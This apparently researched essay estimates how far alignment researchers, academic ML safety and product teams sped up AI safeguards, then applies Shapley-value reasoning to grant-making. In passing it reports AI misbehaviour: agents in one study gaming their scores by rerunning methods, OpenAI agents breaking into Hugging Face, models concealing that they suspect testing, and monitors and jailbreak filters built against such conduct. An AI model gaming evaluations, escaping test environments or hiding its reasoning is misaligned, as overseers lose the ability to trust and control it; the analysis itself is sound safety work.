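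Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that does. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter's responsibility is 1. A and B in the first example get 1/2 each. But if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's equally accurate rock arrives, Suzy gets 1/2 and Billy gets 0. The measure therefore suits a historian asking who built a safeguard, but not someone asking how exposed people would have been without its builder, because that depends on whether someone else was about to build it too.

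### The case for Shapley values, and the replies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argues in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should use Shapley values instead of leave-one-out figures. For example, Newton and Leibniz each made the other unnecessary for the invention of calculus, so leave-one-out gives both of them zero credit, while Shapley values give them half each.

Leave-one-out can also lead people to choose the worse option. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can pay for a joint project that needs both gifts and is worth 15 units of good, or for two separate projects worth 10 each. Under leave-one-out, each can claim 15 units for the joint project but only 10 for a separate one, so both choose the joint project and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. Under Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they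 choose the separate projects.

Sempere also points out that only one formula has all of a short list of attractive properties. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who could stand in for each other get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets none. The shares also don't depend on who arrived first, so people can't get more credit by timing their contributions.

Toby Ord objected in the comments that using Shapley values can lead to bad decisions once other people have made theirs. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project, Alice's $1,000 adds 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, so she should complete the project. Under a simple Shapley calculation, she should spend the money elsewhere. Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other parties' decisions are still open, and treating settled decisions as part of the background. Another commenter replied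 that this is the correct way to apply them, since with Bob's money committed, Alice is the only player left and gets credit for the full 15 units. Both views lead to the same rule, but applying it still requires someone to decide whose choices are open.

A later argument about vaccines dealt largely with that question. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* imagines three teams, each with an independent 50% chance of producing a Covid vaccine. A team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, and the chance of that is 12.5%. Those chances add up to 37.5% across the three teams, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5%. Shapley values split the full 87.5% equally, so each team gets about 29%.

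A critic in the comments replied with a case where the smaller figure is the useful one. In this case, a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team's leave-one-out figure is 1 unit of benefit for 2 of cost, so adding it lowers the net value. Yet each team's Shapley value after costs is 1/3, so if teams acted whenever that value was positive, all three would go ahead. The post had called Shapley values "indisputably correct" for cooperation, but in the exchange its author accepted that they are sometimes the wrong tool. They are better suited to dividing credit for past work, though even there they depend on a choice unrelated to the facts.

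Each community's share depends on how the analyst groups people. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise the figure to 35%. If the state counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the state counts as ten necessary agencies, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, though it sent the same reminders. Similarly, if community B in the first example consists of two institutes that could each have done the whole job, A's share drops from 1.5 years to 1. Counting the alignment community as one body and product teams as a dozen companies therefore biases the result, so the analyst has to settle the grouping before calculating the shares.

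### Headcounts against judgement

Few people have tried to compare these communities in numbers. One attempt, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, was posted in 2020 on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. It argued that people in EA overlooked academics whose work helps with AI safety without aiming at it. It compared these academics with "EA safety", which covers nonprofits, independent researchers and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and roughly matches the alignment community.

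EA safety was tiny. The post counted 94 people who had written on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, 37 of them working full time, and cited a review of 2019 that covered about 110 researchers. Against these it set 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. To find the relevant part of that crowd, it used the formula

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work on capabilities, S the share on short-term safety, CS the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL the part of short-term safety that overlaps with long-term safety. The post then counted each unit of this work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem.

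With invented values of 90% for C, 5% for S, 5% for CS and 10% for SL, the relevant share is 0.95%. Out of 90,000 academics that is 855 people, or 171 after the discount, compared with 110 in EA safety. Academia would then supply 61% of the total. If SL is 2%, however, the discounted number falls to 34 and academia's share to 24%. Nobody has measured SL, and the post warned readers not to trust its averages, claiming only that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as EA's.

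Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who later led Redwood Research, put the chance that the post was roughly right at about 30%. Shlegeris thought alignment needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else would seldom help with its core problems. Shlegeris guessed that EA safety had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented headcounts above, that share would require a discount of about 94%. Another commenter made the same point by analogy with animal welfare, which is still a neglected cause even though a huge academic field studies animals.

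The post's list of academic achievements weakens Shlegeris's figure, at least as a guide to safeguards. The list includes TAMER (Knox and Stone's method for training agents on human feedback) and adversarial training (attacking a model and retraining it on the attacks). The post rated two ideas from EA safety in 2019 as more significant than anything on the list, and Shlegeris cited that rating against the post. One of the two is a theory of how a trained system could develop its own goals. The theory may well matter more in the long run, but it isn't a technique that companies can build into a chatbot, while methods related to TAMER and adversarial training are in use today.

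A headcount gives equal weight to someone who brought a safeguard forward by five years and someone who was six weeks ahead of a rival. A judgement of value can separate them in principle, but Shlegeris gave a single figure for the whole alignment problem and was a member of the community it favoured. The post's author disclosed being a PhD student as a conflict of interest. Both estimates are shares of past work, which don't show what would have happened if one side had been missing. The boundary between the communities matters here too, since perhaps a third of what the post counted as EA safety took place at universities.

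### Dangerous-capability tests

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, including some on biology and cybersecurity. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The model was bad at both. March 2023 is a reasonable arrival date for this safeguard, and the alignment community clearly contributed to it.

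Researchers outside the alignment community were doing closely related work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company showed that software for designing medicines could also propose thousands of highly toxic molecules. They had looked into it because the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control had asked them to speak. A month after GPT-4 came out, Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes, chemists and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, described an automated chemist built on such models and tested whether it would help with dangerous substances. In December 2023 Meta published CyberSecEval, which tests whether models write insecure code or assist with cyberattacks. These people came from chemistry, arms control and computer security, so the skills would have been available without the alignment community.

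However, they mostly tested systems they had built themselves or that were already public. The safeguard requires a company to test its own model before release and act on the results. This does badly on the first question about demand, since it doesn't give customers a better product, and only moderately on the second, because a company that looks for a danger may have to announce one. Regulation is the most promising source of demand. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test for biological and cyber risks before release. Governments have their own reasons to worry about weapons, but warnings from alignment researchers had helped put AI on their agenda.

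The tests have since become routine and expensive. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* studies what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models in 2026, after incidents in which the test environments had not been properly sealed. A company with only a weak reason to test might have stopped testing for good.

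Without paid alignment work, some test of this kind would probably have arrived by the time of Meta's test, a delay of nine months. The delay may have been longer, because Meta's test came after OpenAI's example and the White House promises. Tests of comparable depth, with experts working alongside the model and a threshold that triggers protections, seem likely to have arrived about two years late. That delay could have reached four years if companies had settled for tests that were easy to pass.

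### Monitors of internal activity

The detectors that companies now run inside their models descend from university research. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, introduced the linear probe to find out what each layer of a neural network had learned. For every token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a long list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. The probe gives each number a learned weight and adds them up:

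score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford used a related method to recover the grammar of sentences from a model's activations. The researchers in this line of work were not trying to safeguard a product.

The alignment community saw that use. Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside a model for signs of which statements were true, regardless of what it wrote, and Andy Zou and colleagues looked for concepts such as honesty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites both groups as well as Alain and Bengio. The Anthropic system it describes works in the same two stages as the cyber safeguard on Fable 5.1, beginning with a linear probe on all traffic. The system needed about an eighth as much computing power as a two-stage version without probes, and about a fortieth as much as an earlier version in which one classifier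 checked every exchange. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an older Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons.

Also in January 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues) reported that Google DeepMind had put probes into Gemini, Google's main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's best setup sent about 8% of prompts to a second language model and made fewer errors than that model did alone.

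The two companies' work appeared in the same month, but it was not independent. Kramár and colleagues build on earlier probe work from Anthropic, and both teams include well-known alignment researchers, among them Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda at DeepMind and Jan Leike at Anthropic. The overlap in timing is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without the alignment community.

Cost is better evidence. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the bill, while a probe reuses numbers that the main model has already computed. Any company with an expensive filter would want that saving, and the method had been public since 2016. The idea of following a quick screen with a careful one is older still, and Paul Viola and Michael Jones used it in 2001 to find faces in images. The last prerequisite, the expensive filter,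 arrived in early 2025, and probes followed within about a year. So product engineers were probably the closest behind. But they would have started only once they had such a filter to replace, and without the alignment community the weapons filter would have come six months to two years late.

Far fewer people did the work behind monitors that look for a model's own misbehaviour. University research on making AI transparent was already popular enough in 2020 for the forum post to call it a huge academic fad, but much of it aimed to explain single decisions to users. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to work out how all the parts of a network function. Amodei is Olah's colleague, so his testimony is not independent, but Anthropic's large share of interpretability papers supports it.

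How much today's monitors owe to that ambitious programme is less certain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to methods with a direct use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Some of the resulting tools have no obvious commercial origin. Customers would hardly have asked, for example, for a way to find cases in which a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revealed such cases before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It trains one copy of a model to put its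 activations into words and another to rebuild the activations from those words.

Without paid alignment work, a probe against misuse might therefore have arrived as little as six months late, and a monitor for hidden misbehaviour as much as five years late. Two years is a fair middle guess for the safeguard as a whole.

### What robustness and anomaly detection added

Linear probes came from a university, but not from academic ML safety as defined here, since Alain and Bengio weren't studying robustness, anomaly detection or distribution shift. Removing academic ML safety would therefore leave linear probes in place but take away knowledge of how detectors fail.

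The main obstacle for Kramár and colleagues was distribution shift, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens hides 10 harmful ones that score 5 each, while the other 990 score −0.1. The average score is about −0.05, which looks harmless, but the highest is 5. The team got better results on long prompts with a design that keeps the highest scores, and they tested each probe on kinds of data missing from its training. An engineer without the academic literature would have met the same problem as soon as harmful long prompts got past the probe, so the literature probably provided a head start of months.

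The main contribution to filters was the practice of attacking one's own defence. Cunningham and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's work on adversarial evaluation when they warn that attackers usually find a way round a defence that used to work. Companies have since automated much of the attacking. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it met its goal of building a system that finds weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The practice also had other sources, since computer security had a tradition of hiring attackers and Facebook's chatbot researchers were already using people to break their classifiers in 2019.

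Robustness research contributed little to training with human feedback, which came out of reinforcement learning, or to dangerous-capability tests, which draw more on security and biology. Anomaly detection seems to have contributed least. Filters and probes are trained on labelled examples of harm to detect similar cases, whereas an anomaly detector flags anything unusual, and most unusual requests to a chatbot are harmless.

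### The combined ranking

The next table gives the author's own estimates of the delay in months, with the middle guess in brackets. Each estimate assumes that one community stops its paid work on safeguards in January 2015, but that AI companies still exist and their engineers still put finished techniques into products. The table groups Wikimedia with the product teams. It omits the AI ethics field because that field's absence would probably not have delayed any of these safeguards by more than three months, although the field influenced what companies measure and publish.

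| Safeguard | Alignment community | Academic ML safety | Product teams | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 4–49 (18) | 0–3 (1) | 0–12 (4) | Older academic methods existed, but companies were slow to want them |
| Filters for abuse | 0–2 (0) | 0–6 (2) | 6–36 (18) | Websites and chatbot makers needed them and built them |
| Filters for help with weapons | 6–24 (12) | 0–9 (3) | 3–12 (6) | One community wanted them early, and it adapted moderation tools |
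| Dangerous-capability tests | 9–48 (24) | 0–3 (1) | 0–6 (2) | Outside experts had the skills, but companies had little reason to ask them |
| Monitors of internal activity | 6–60 (24) | 0–12 (4) | 0–6 (2) | Cost would have led to misuse probes, but few people wanted to detect misaligned models |

If all five rows count equally, the middle guesses average 15.6 months for the alignment community, 6.4 for product teams and 2.2 for academic ML safety. This ranking could be wrong, because the alignment community's average would fall to 5.0 if all its true values were at the low end of their ranges, and the product teams' average would rise to 14.4 if all of theirs were at the high end.

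These leave-one-out figures understate the contributions of communities that could have done each other's work. Suppose that removing both the alignment community and the product teams would have delayed the weapons filter by 30 months. With only the alignment community, the filter would have arrived 24 months sooner than with neither, and with only the product teams, 18 months sooner. Their Shapley values are 18 and 12 months, compared with leave-one-out figures of 12 and 6. The alignment community still ranks first, but its share falls from twice the product teams' share to one and a half times. Calculating Shapley values for all four communities would require estimates for 15 hypothetical worlds per safeguard. Most of those worlds lack two or more communities, and guesses about them are even less reliable than those in the table.

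The weight given to each safeguard can reverse the ranking of the communities. Insults and harassment are far more common than attempts to build weapons, so someone who cares mainly about everyday harm might give abuse filters most of the weight.

| Weighting or clock | Alignment community | Product teams | Academic ML safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 70% on abuse filters, the rest shared equally | 5.9 | 13.7 | 2.1 |
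| Nothing on abuse filters | 19.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Exposure gap, equal weights | 9.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Exposure gap, dangerous AI six months later without the alignment community | 6.0 | 5.6 | 1.2 |

Product teams rank first when abuse filters get more than about 47% of the weight. Someone worried mainly about catastrophes would rank the alignment community far ahead.

The last two rows use the exposure gap, which counts a delay only from the time there is something to protect against. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and switched on its filters. A two-year delay would have pushed capability tests back to March 2025, just before that, so the middle guess for them adds nothing to the gap. For monitors, the assumed start of the danger is July 2026, when Anthropic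 disclosed its incidents with cyber tests. A delay from January 2026 to January 2028 therefore counts as 18 months instead of 24. This method understates the value of early testing, since two years of practice presumably made the 2025 tests better.

The bottom row accounts for the criticism that alignment researchers sped up AI itself. If dangerous abilities would have come six months later without them, the alignment community's lead almost disappears. Christiano's and Habryka's figures for ChatGPT imply a lag of 1 to 16 weeks, which would leave it ahead. But those figures cover only one product, and founding whole companies could have sped up AI more.

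The results depend even more on what the estimate removes than on how it measures delay. Removing one institution at a time would shrink the differences in the ranking. For example, Google DeepMind had probes in use by the month Anthropic described its new system, so neither company's absence would have delayed probes much. If the alignment community had never formed, Anthropic would probably not exist, and perhaps OpenAI wouldn't either. The calendar delays from that community's absence would then be much longer than those in the table, but the dangers would also arrive later, so the exposure gap might grow or shrink.

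Academic ML safety ranks last partly because its definition is narrow and the removal starts only in January 2015, when the basic work on adversarial examples already existed. Removing all university research on machine learning, which the 2020 post's headcount included, would also remove linear probes, preference learning and much of the neural network research behind the models themselves. There would then be hardly any chatbots to safeguard, and academia would rank first in every row by a margin of years.

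## Using the estimates to decide what to fund

The alignment community ranks first when the five safeguards count equally. But the ranking covers everything the communities have done since January 2015, and companies now pay for much of that work themselves, so the ranking alone is not enough reason for a grant-maker to give the next million dollars to alignment researchers.

### Past credit and the next grant

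Estimates of past delay are a reasonable basis for a reward, such as a prize or a payment for finished work. Someone choosing the next grant needs the *marginal value*, which is the good done by the next unit of money or work rather than the average for past units. This means estimating what would happen if one grant were removed from 2027 onwards and everyone else, including other funders, were free to respond, rather than what would have happened if a community had been removed from 2015 onwards.

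The average and the marginal value can differ a lot even if a community is as good as it ever was, because funders usually pay for the best ideas first. Suppose that the time a community gains depends on its total spending S, in millions of dollars, as

months gained = 20 × ln(1 + S / 10)

After $90 million in total spending, the community has gained 46 months, an average of 0.51 months per million. The next million adds only about 20 / (10 + 90) = 0.20 months. At $315 million, the average is still 0.22 months per million, but the next million adds only 0.06.

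Money for AI safety is growing quickly, as these figures from the *AI safety funder bulletin* show.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

The four rows add up to $490 million in 2025 and $1.7 billion in 2026, though some of the money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another. Future totals are uncertain. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of giving depended on AI companies' stock-market listings. Austin Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and how much that would reduce safety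 funding. One commenter thought this might not matter much, because safety money would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

Returns don't always fall as spending rises. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI was making technical safety research more productive. Christiano's disappointing follow-up work on GPT-3 fits this view. A grant for the same project could have achieved little in 2020 and a lot in 2024.

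Human feedback also shows that a past success can be a poor choice for the next grant. The middle estimate was that it would have arrived 18 months later without the alignment community, but companies now pay for the human comparisons it requires. A donor who bought more of them would mostly be saving the companies money. A group with an excellent record of monitoring written reasoning may also have less to offer than it did two years ago, as models write down less of their thinking.

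A good record is still some reason to fund researchers. Those who worked on control before any company wanted it may be good at spotting the next neglected problem, and a funder can back their judgement without assuming that their old methods will work again.

### An example in which the ranking reverses

In this invented example, communities A and B each ask for $2 million for a new project.

| | A | B |
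|---|---|---|
| Past spending | $50 million | $40 million |
| Past delay avoided, added up over all safeguards | 50 months | 10 months |
| **Past delay avoided per $1 million** | **1.0 months** | **0.25 months** |
| Chance that the new project succeeds | 50% | 20% |
| Months gained if it succeeds and nobody else does the work | 6 | 10 |
| Chance that someone else would do the work just as soon | 90% | 40% |
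| Expected months gained | 0.5 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| **Expected months gained per $1 million** | **0.15 months** | **0.6 months** |

Community A achieved four times as much per dollar as Community B in the past, but additional funding would now achieve four times as much at B. Although A's project is more likely to succeed, funding it would achieve less because a company will probably do the same work anyway.

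The projects would be equally good if the chance of someone else doing A's work were 60% instead of 90%. A funder would therefore learn more from asking companies about their plans than from refining the estimate of A's past effect. The comparison also assumes that a month of either safeguard is worth the same. If a month of A's safeguard prevents five times as much harm, A is slightly better, with 0.75 against the other project's 0.6.

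### What funders have documented

GiveWell models how many months a health grant gains, but AI safety funders mostly argue in other terms in their documents. The closest thing to an attribution study is a late 2020 survey in which Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked about 200 people what had most increased the good they expected to do. Most of them did or were interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes much of AI safety. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the goal was to make better grants to support such people and increase their number.

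On one measure, based on each person's few largest influences, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, direct contact with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. A funder can't convert these shares into delays. Respondents were asked whether something else would have had a similar effect, but the published shares aren't reduced to reflect their answers. The shares also don't account for what each organisation cost, so they can't show which one did the most good per dollar.

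Rose also warned that the survey mainly captured success stories, because people the same organisations had driven away wouldn't be among the respondents. Most of the influences probably dated from 2015 to 2018. Coefficient Giving treated the results as one kind of evidence among many and announced no change in grantmaking policy in the published findings. How much the results affected any particular grant isn't documented.

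The survey has some bearing on *hits-based giving*, Coefficient Giving's long-standing policy of accepting that most grants may achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. Suppose one grant in ten gains 50 months and the other nine gain nothing. The average is 5 months, but nine grantees in ten have nothing to show, so a funder who supported only those with a visible success would miss most future hits. Before the survey, Rose's team would have thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had over 100 times the effect of the rest. The answers suggested smaller differences, though still large ones. That weakens the case for betting everything on a few exceptional projects, at least in community-building. However, the true differences may be larger than the answers suggest, because people who divide up credit for their own careers tend to give a little to everyone.

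Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research in 2025 offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. It justified the funding by two future risks, that AI able to do most office work might develop goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and that current safety methods may stop working on models far more capable than people. It did not estimate how much earlier grants had sped anything up. Its 21 research areas lean towards subjects that the evaluators already knew. A gap can close within a year of a funder advertising it, as happened with one of these areas, monitoring with probes, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both developed for their own models by January 2026.

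The method closest to a marginal estimate appears in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the funder's technical team. Trainees write up possible projects by importance (how much the problem matters), neglectedness (how few others are working on it) and tractability (how much progress extra work could make). Neglectedness is a rough proxy for whether someone else would do the work just as soon.

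*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million and announces a call for founders of new safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* justifies the call by pointing to critical problems "that no one owns", which is again a claim about who else is working on them. The funder cites past achievements more when it tries to attract other donors. Its 2025 appeal credits Redwood Research with pioneering work on control that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since taken up, but doesn't estimate when others would have started. Redwood now has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Stan.

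The UK AI Security Institute runs its own grant programme, the Alignment Project. In the first round, more than 800 applications from 42 countries competed for £27 million, and 60 projects won, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute wanted to remove barriers to alignment research by paying for people, time and computing power. It judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Past results could count as evidence of capability, but the published criteria don't include counterfactual delay. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the programme, so companies sometimes pay for safety research that they don't do themselves.

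The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open another funding round in the summer of 2026. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. When a funder of that size reduces its funding, the marginal value of other funders' money in the same area rises, whatever the researchers' past record.

Retroactive funding makes the most direct use of credit for past work, because a funder can set the price by estimating how long safeguards would have been delayed without that work. The funder promises to pay for useful work after it is finished, and researchers or their investors carry the risk until then. If a project has a 20% chance of success and the funder would pay $1 million for the result, an investor who trusts the promise can invest up to $200,000. In 2015 Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace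 tried this on a small scale by buying "certificates of impact" for finished projects.

The price a funder pays for completed work depends on how it divides credit. If two teams finish the same safeguard in the same month, a leave-one-out test gives both of them nothing, because each team's work would have been done by the other anyway, and neither would trust the scheme again. Shapley values would split the payment between them. Hindsight bias can also push prices down. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call and the Alignment Project avoid these problems by paying for proposed work.

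### Paying for what companies won't do

In the invented example, B's project wins mainly because others are less likely to do the same work. Delaney and Guest apply similar reasoning to the whole field in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* and argue that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps. Delaney and colleagues had warned in 2024 that model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

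The gaps a funder finds depend on what they count as safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, had declined. A funder worried mainly about everyday harm would see alignment as one of the better-served parts of the field.

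A funder who relies on publications can also misjudge what companies are doing. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites several sources suggesting that leading companies keep at least some safety research internal. The funder might therefore pay to develop a method that one company already has. The work could still help competitors who haven't seen the method, but it would save much less time than the funder expected.

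Some work is neglected because it is unpromising, but funders disagree about which work that is. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call set a high bar for proposals on more transparent model designs and on entirely new ways to align superintelligence, and encouraged applicants to choose other topics. The Alignment Project, by contrast, supports LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is developing a system meant to be safe by design. Long shots like this are hard to compare with ordinary projects because nobody can tell a 1% chance of success from a 2% chance by reading a proposal. A 2% chance of gaining ten years is worth 2.4 months on average, slightly more than the two months expected from a 50% chance of gaining four months, but a 1% chance of gaining ten years is worth only 1.2 months.

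A forecast of what companies won't do can also go out of date quickly, as the 2024 one partly did. Outside work can change what companies want, as may have happened with control. A donor who refused to fund anything a company might eventually adopt would have turned Redwood down. It would be better for donors to ask whether companies would start soon enough without the grant.

### When donors count only their own effect

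David Manheim argues in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that donors who each maximise their own counterfactual effect coordinate badly. They try to get someone else to pay for a project so they can keep their money for other things, even when everyone wants the project to happen. One of Manheim's examples is a GiveWell analysis of whether its malaria grants would lead the Global Fund, a large international health funder, to give less.

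Judging each team only by what its absence would change can leave worthwhile work undone, as a variation on Manheim's vaccine example shows. Suppose that a vaccine is worth three times the cost of one attempt, and that each of three teams has an independent 50% chance of producing it. A team that expects the other two to go ahead has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so its expected effect is worth 0.375 times its cost. If all three teams reason this way, none makes an attempt, although a single attempt would have had an expected value of 1.5 times its cost.

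A commenter replied that 12.5% is the wrong figure if the other teams might stay out, and that teams with the same goals can talk and agree on how many should try. In this case only one should, because a second attempt adds a benefit of only 0.75 for a cost of 1.

Shapley values don't solve the problem. If the three teams share the credit equally, each gets 0.875 times its cost, which is still too little, so again nobody tries. Another commenter objected that Shapley values can help a funder reward finished work or judge a track record but don't show which grant to make. The commenter thought donors should model counterfactuals better instead. Manheim answered that this advice amounts to telling donors to get the right answer and leaves open how they should cooperate. Manheim is right that a better model alone won't help two donors who are each waiting for the other. But a few funders supply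 most of the money for AI safety, so they can often settle this by calling each other.

Matching arrangements create a similar problem. Many groups want less than half of their money to come from any one source. According to Coefficient Giving, a dollar from another donor can therefore unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. If a donor gives $1 million and unlocks another million, the donor and Good Ventures could each claim credit for the whole $2 million. The donor should also subtract what the second million would have done elsewhere. If Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it on something 80% as good, unlocking it adds the equivalent of $200,000.

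Coefficient Giving also says it can typically direct outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. This is mostly because Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving thinks are excellent, and because some policy groups benefit from donors who share their politics or nationality. This is the right kind of comparison for a donor because it concerns the effect of additional money. But the article doesn't show how Coefficient Giving arrived at the range, and Coefficient Giving wrote it to recruit donors.

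### Whether AI can do the research

A grant to a safety researcher gains less time if an AI system could soon do the same work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do such work, during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and a small open model with each fault. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result so the others could build on it.

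Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed on each benchmark. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a method had to do well on all of them. Closing 40%, 40% and 10% of the gaps gives a combined score of 25%, and closing none of the gap on any one benchmark gives zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

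For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in technical safety research each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

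A more important result for a funder is that the agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips.

In a setup closer to a company's real work, the team also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

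The study's check on general abilities could miss a drop of about 11 points, and for all ten faults the models became somewhat worse at following instructions. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but these agents did little to hide the cheating.

For faults that researchers can already measure, such agents should shorten the delay from losing any one group. If agents raised the success rate of each of two remaining groups from 0.25 to 1.25 per year, the expected delay would fall from two years to under five months. Paying a person to design one more training method to reduce flattery therefore looks much less worthwhile than it did a few years ago.

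Without a benchmark, agents have no target to optimise for. Chen and colleagues mention faults that are new or rare, and others that may appear only when a model works on a task for days. They also found that optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce a general improvement, so someone has to build several different tests for each fault. If agents are cheap, people who discover faults, build tests and catch cheating could become more valuable, because their work would be the last prerequisite to arrive.

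Faster research could also bring dangerous abilities forward. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback is easier to get in capability research. The exposure gap would then widen, and each month gained would be worth more. If agents reduce the time a grant gains from ten months to two, each month must be five times as valuable for the grant to keep its value.

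Automation also limits how much time today's grants can save. If AI agents would produce a monitor by mid-2028 anyway, a project that finishes at the end of 2027 saves at most six months, and a three-year project that starts now saves nothing. Work on that monitor is worth funding only if it is quick, while slower projects make more sense for problems that agents are unlikely to solve soon.

### A checklist for a grant-maker

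- Write down who else would do the work and when, after asking companies and other funders about their plans.
- Multiply the chance of success by the months gained and by the chance that nobody else would be as quick, then divide by the cost. Use the applicants' past effect only as evidence for these numbers.
- Estimate when the danger will arrive. Months gained before then prevent no harm directly.
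- If few people work on the problem, ask someone who rejected it why they did.
- Check whether AI agents could do the work with existing benchmarks. If they could, consider paying for a benchmark that doesn't exist yet.
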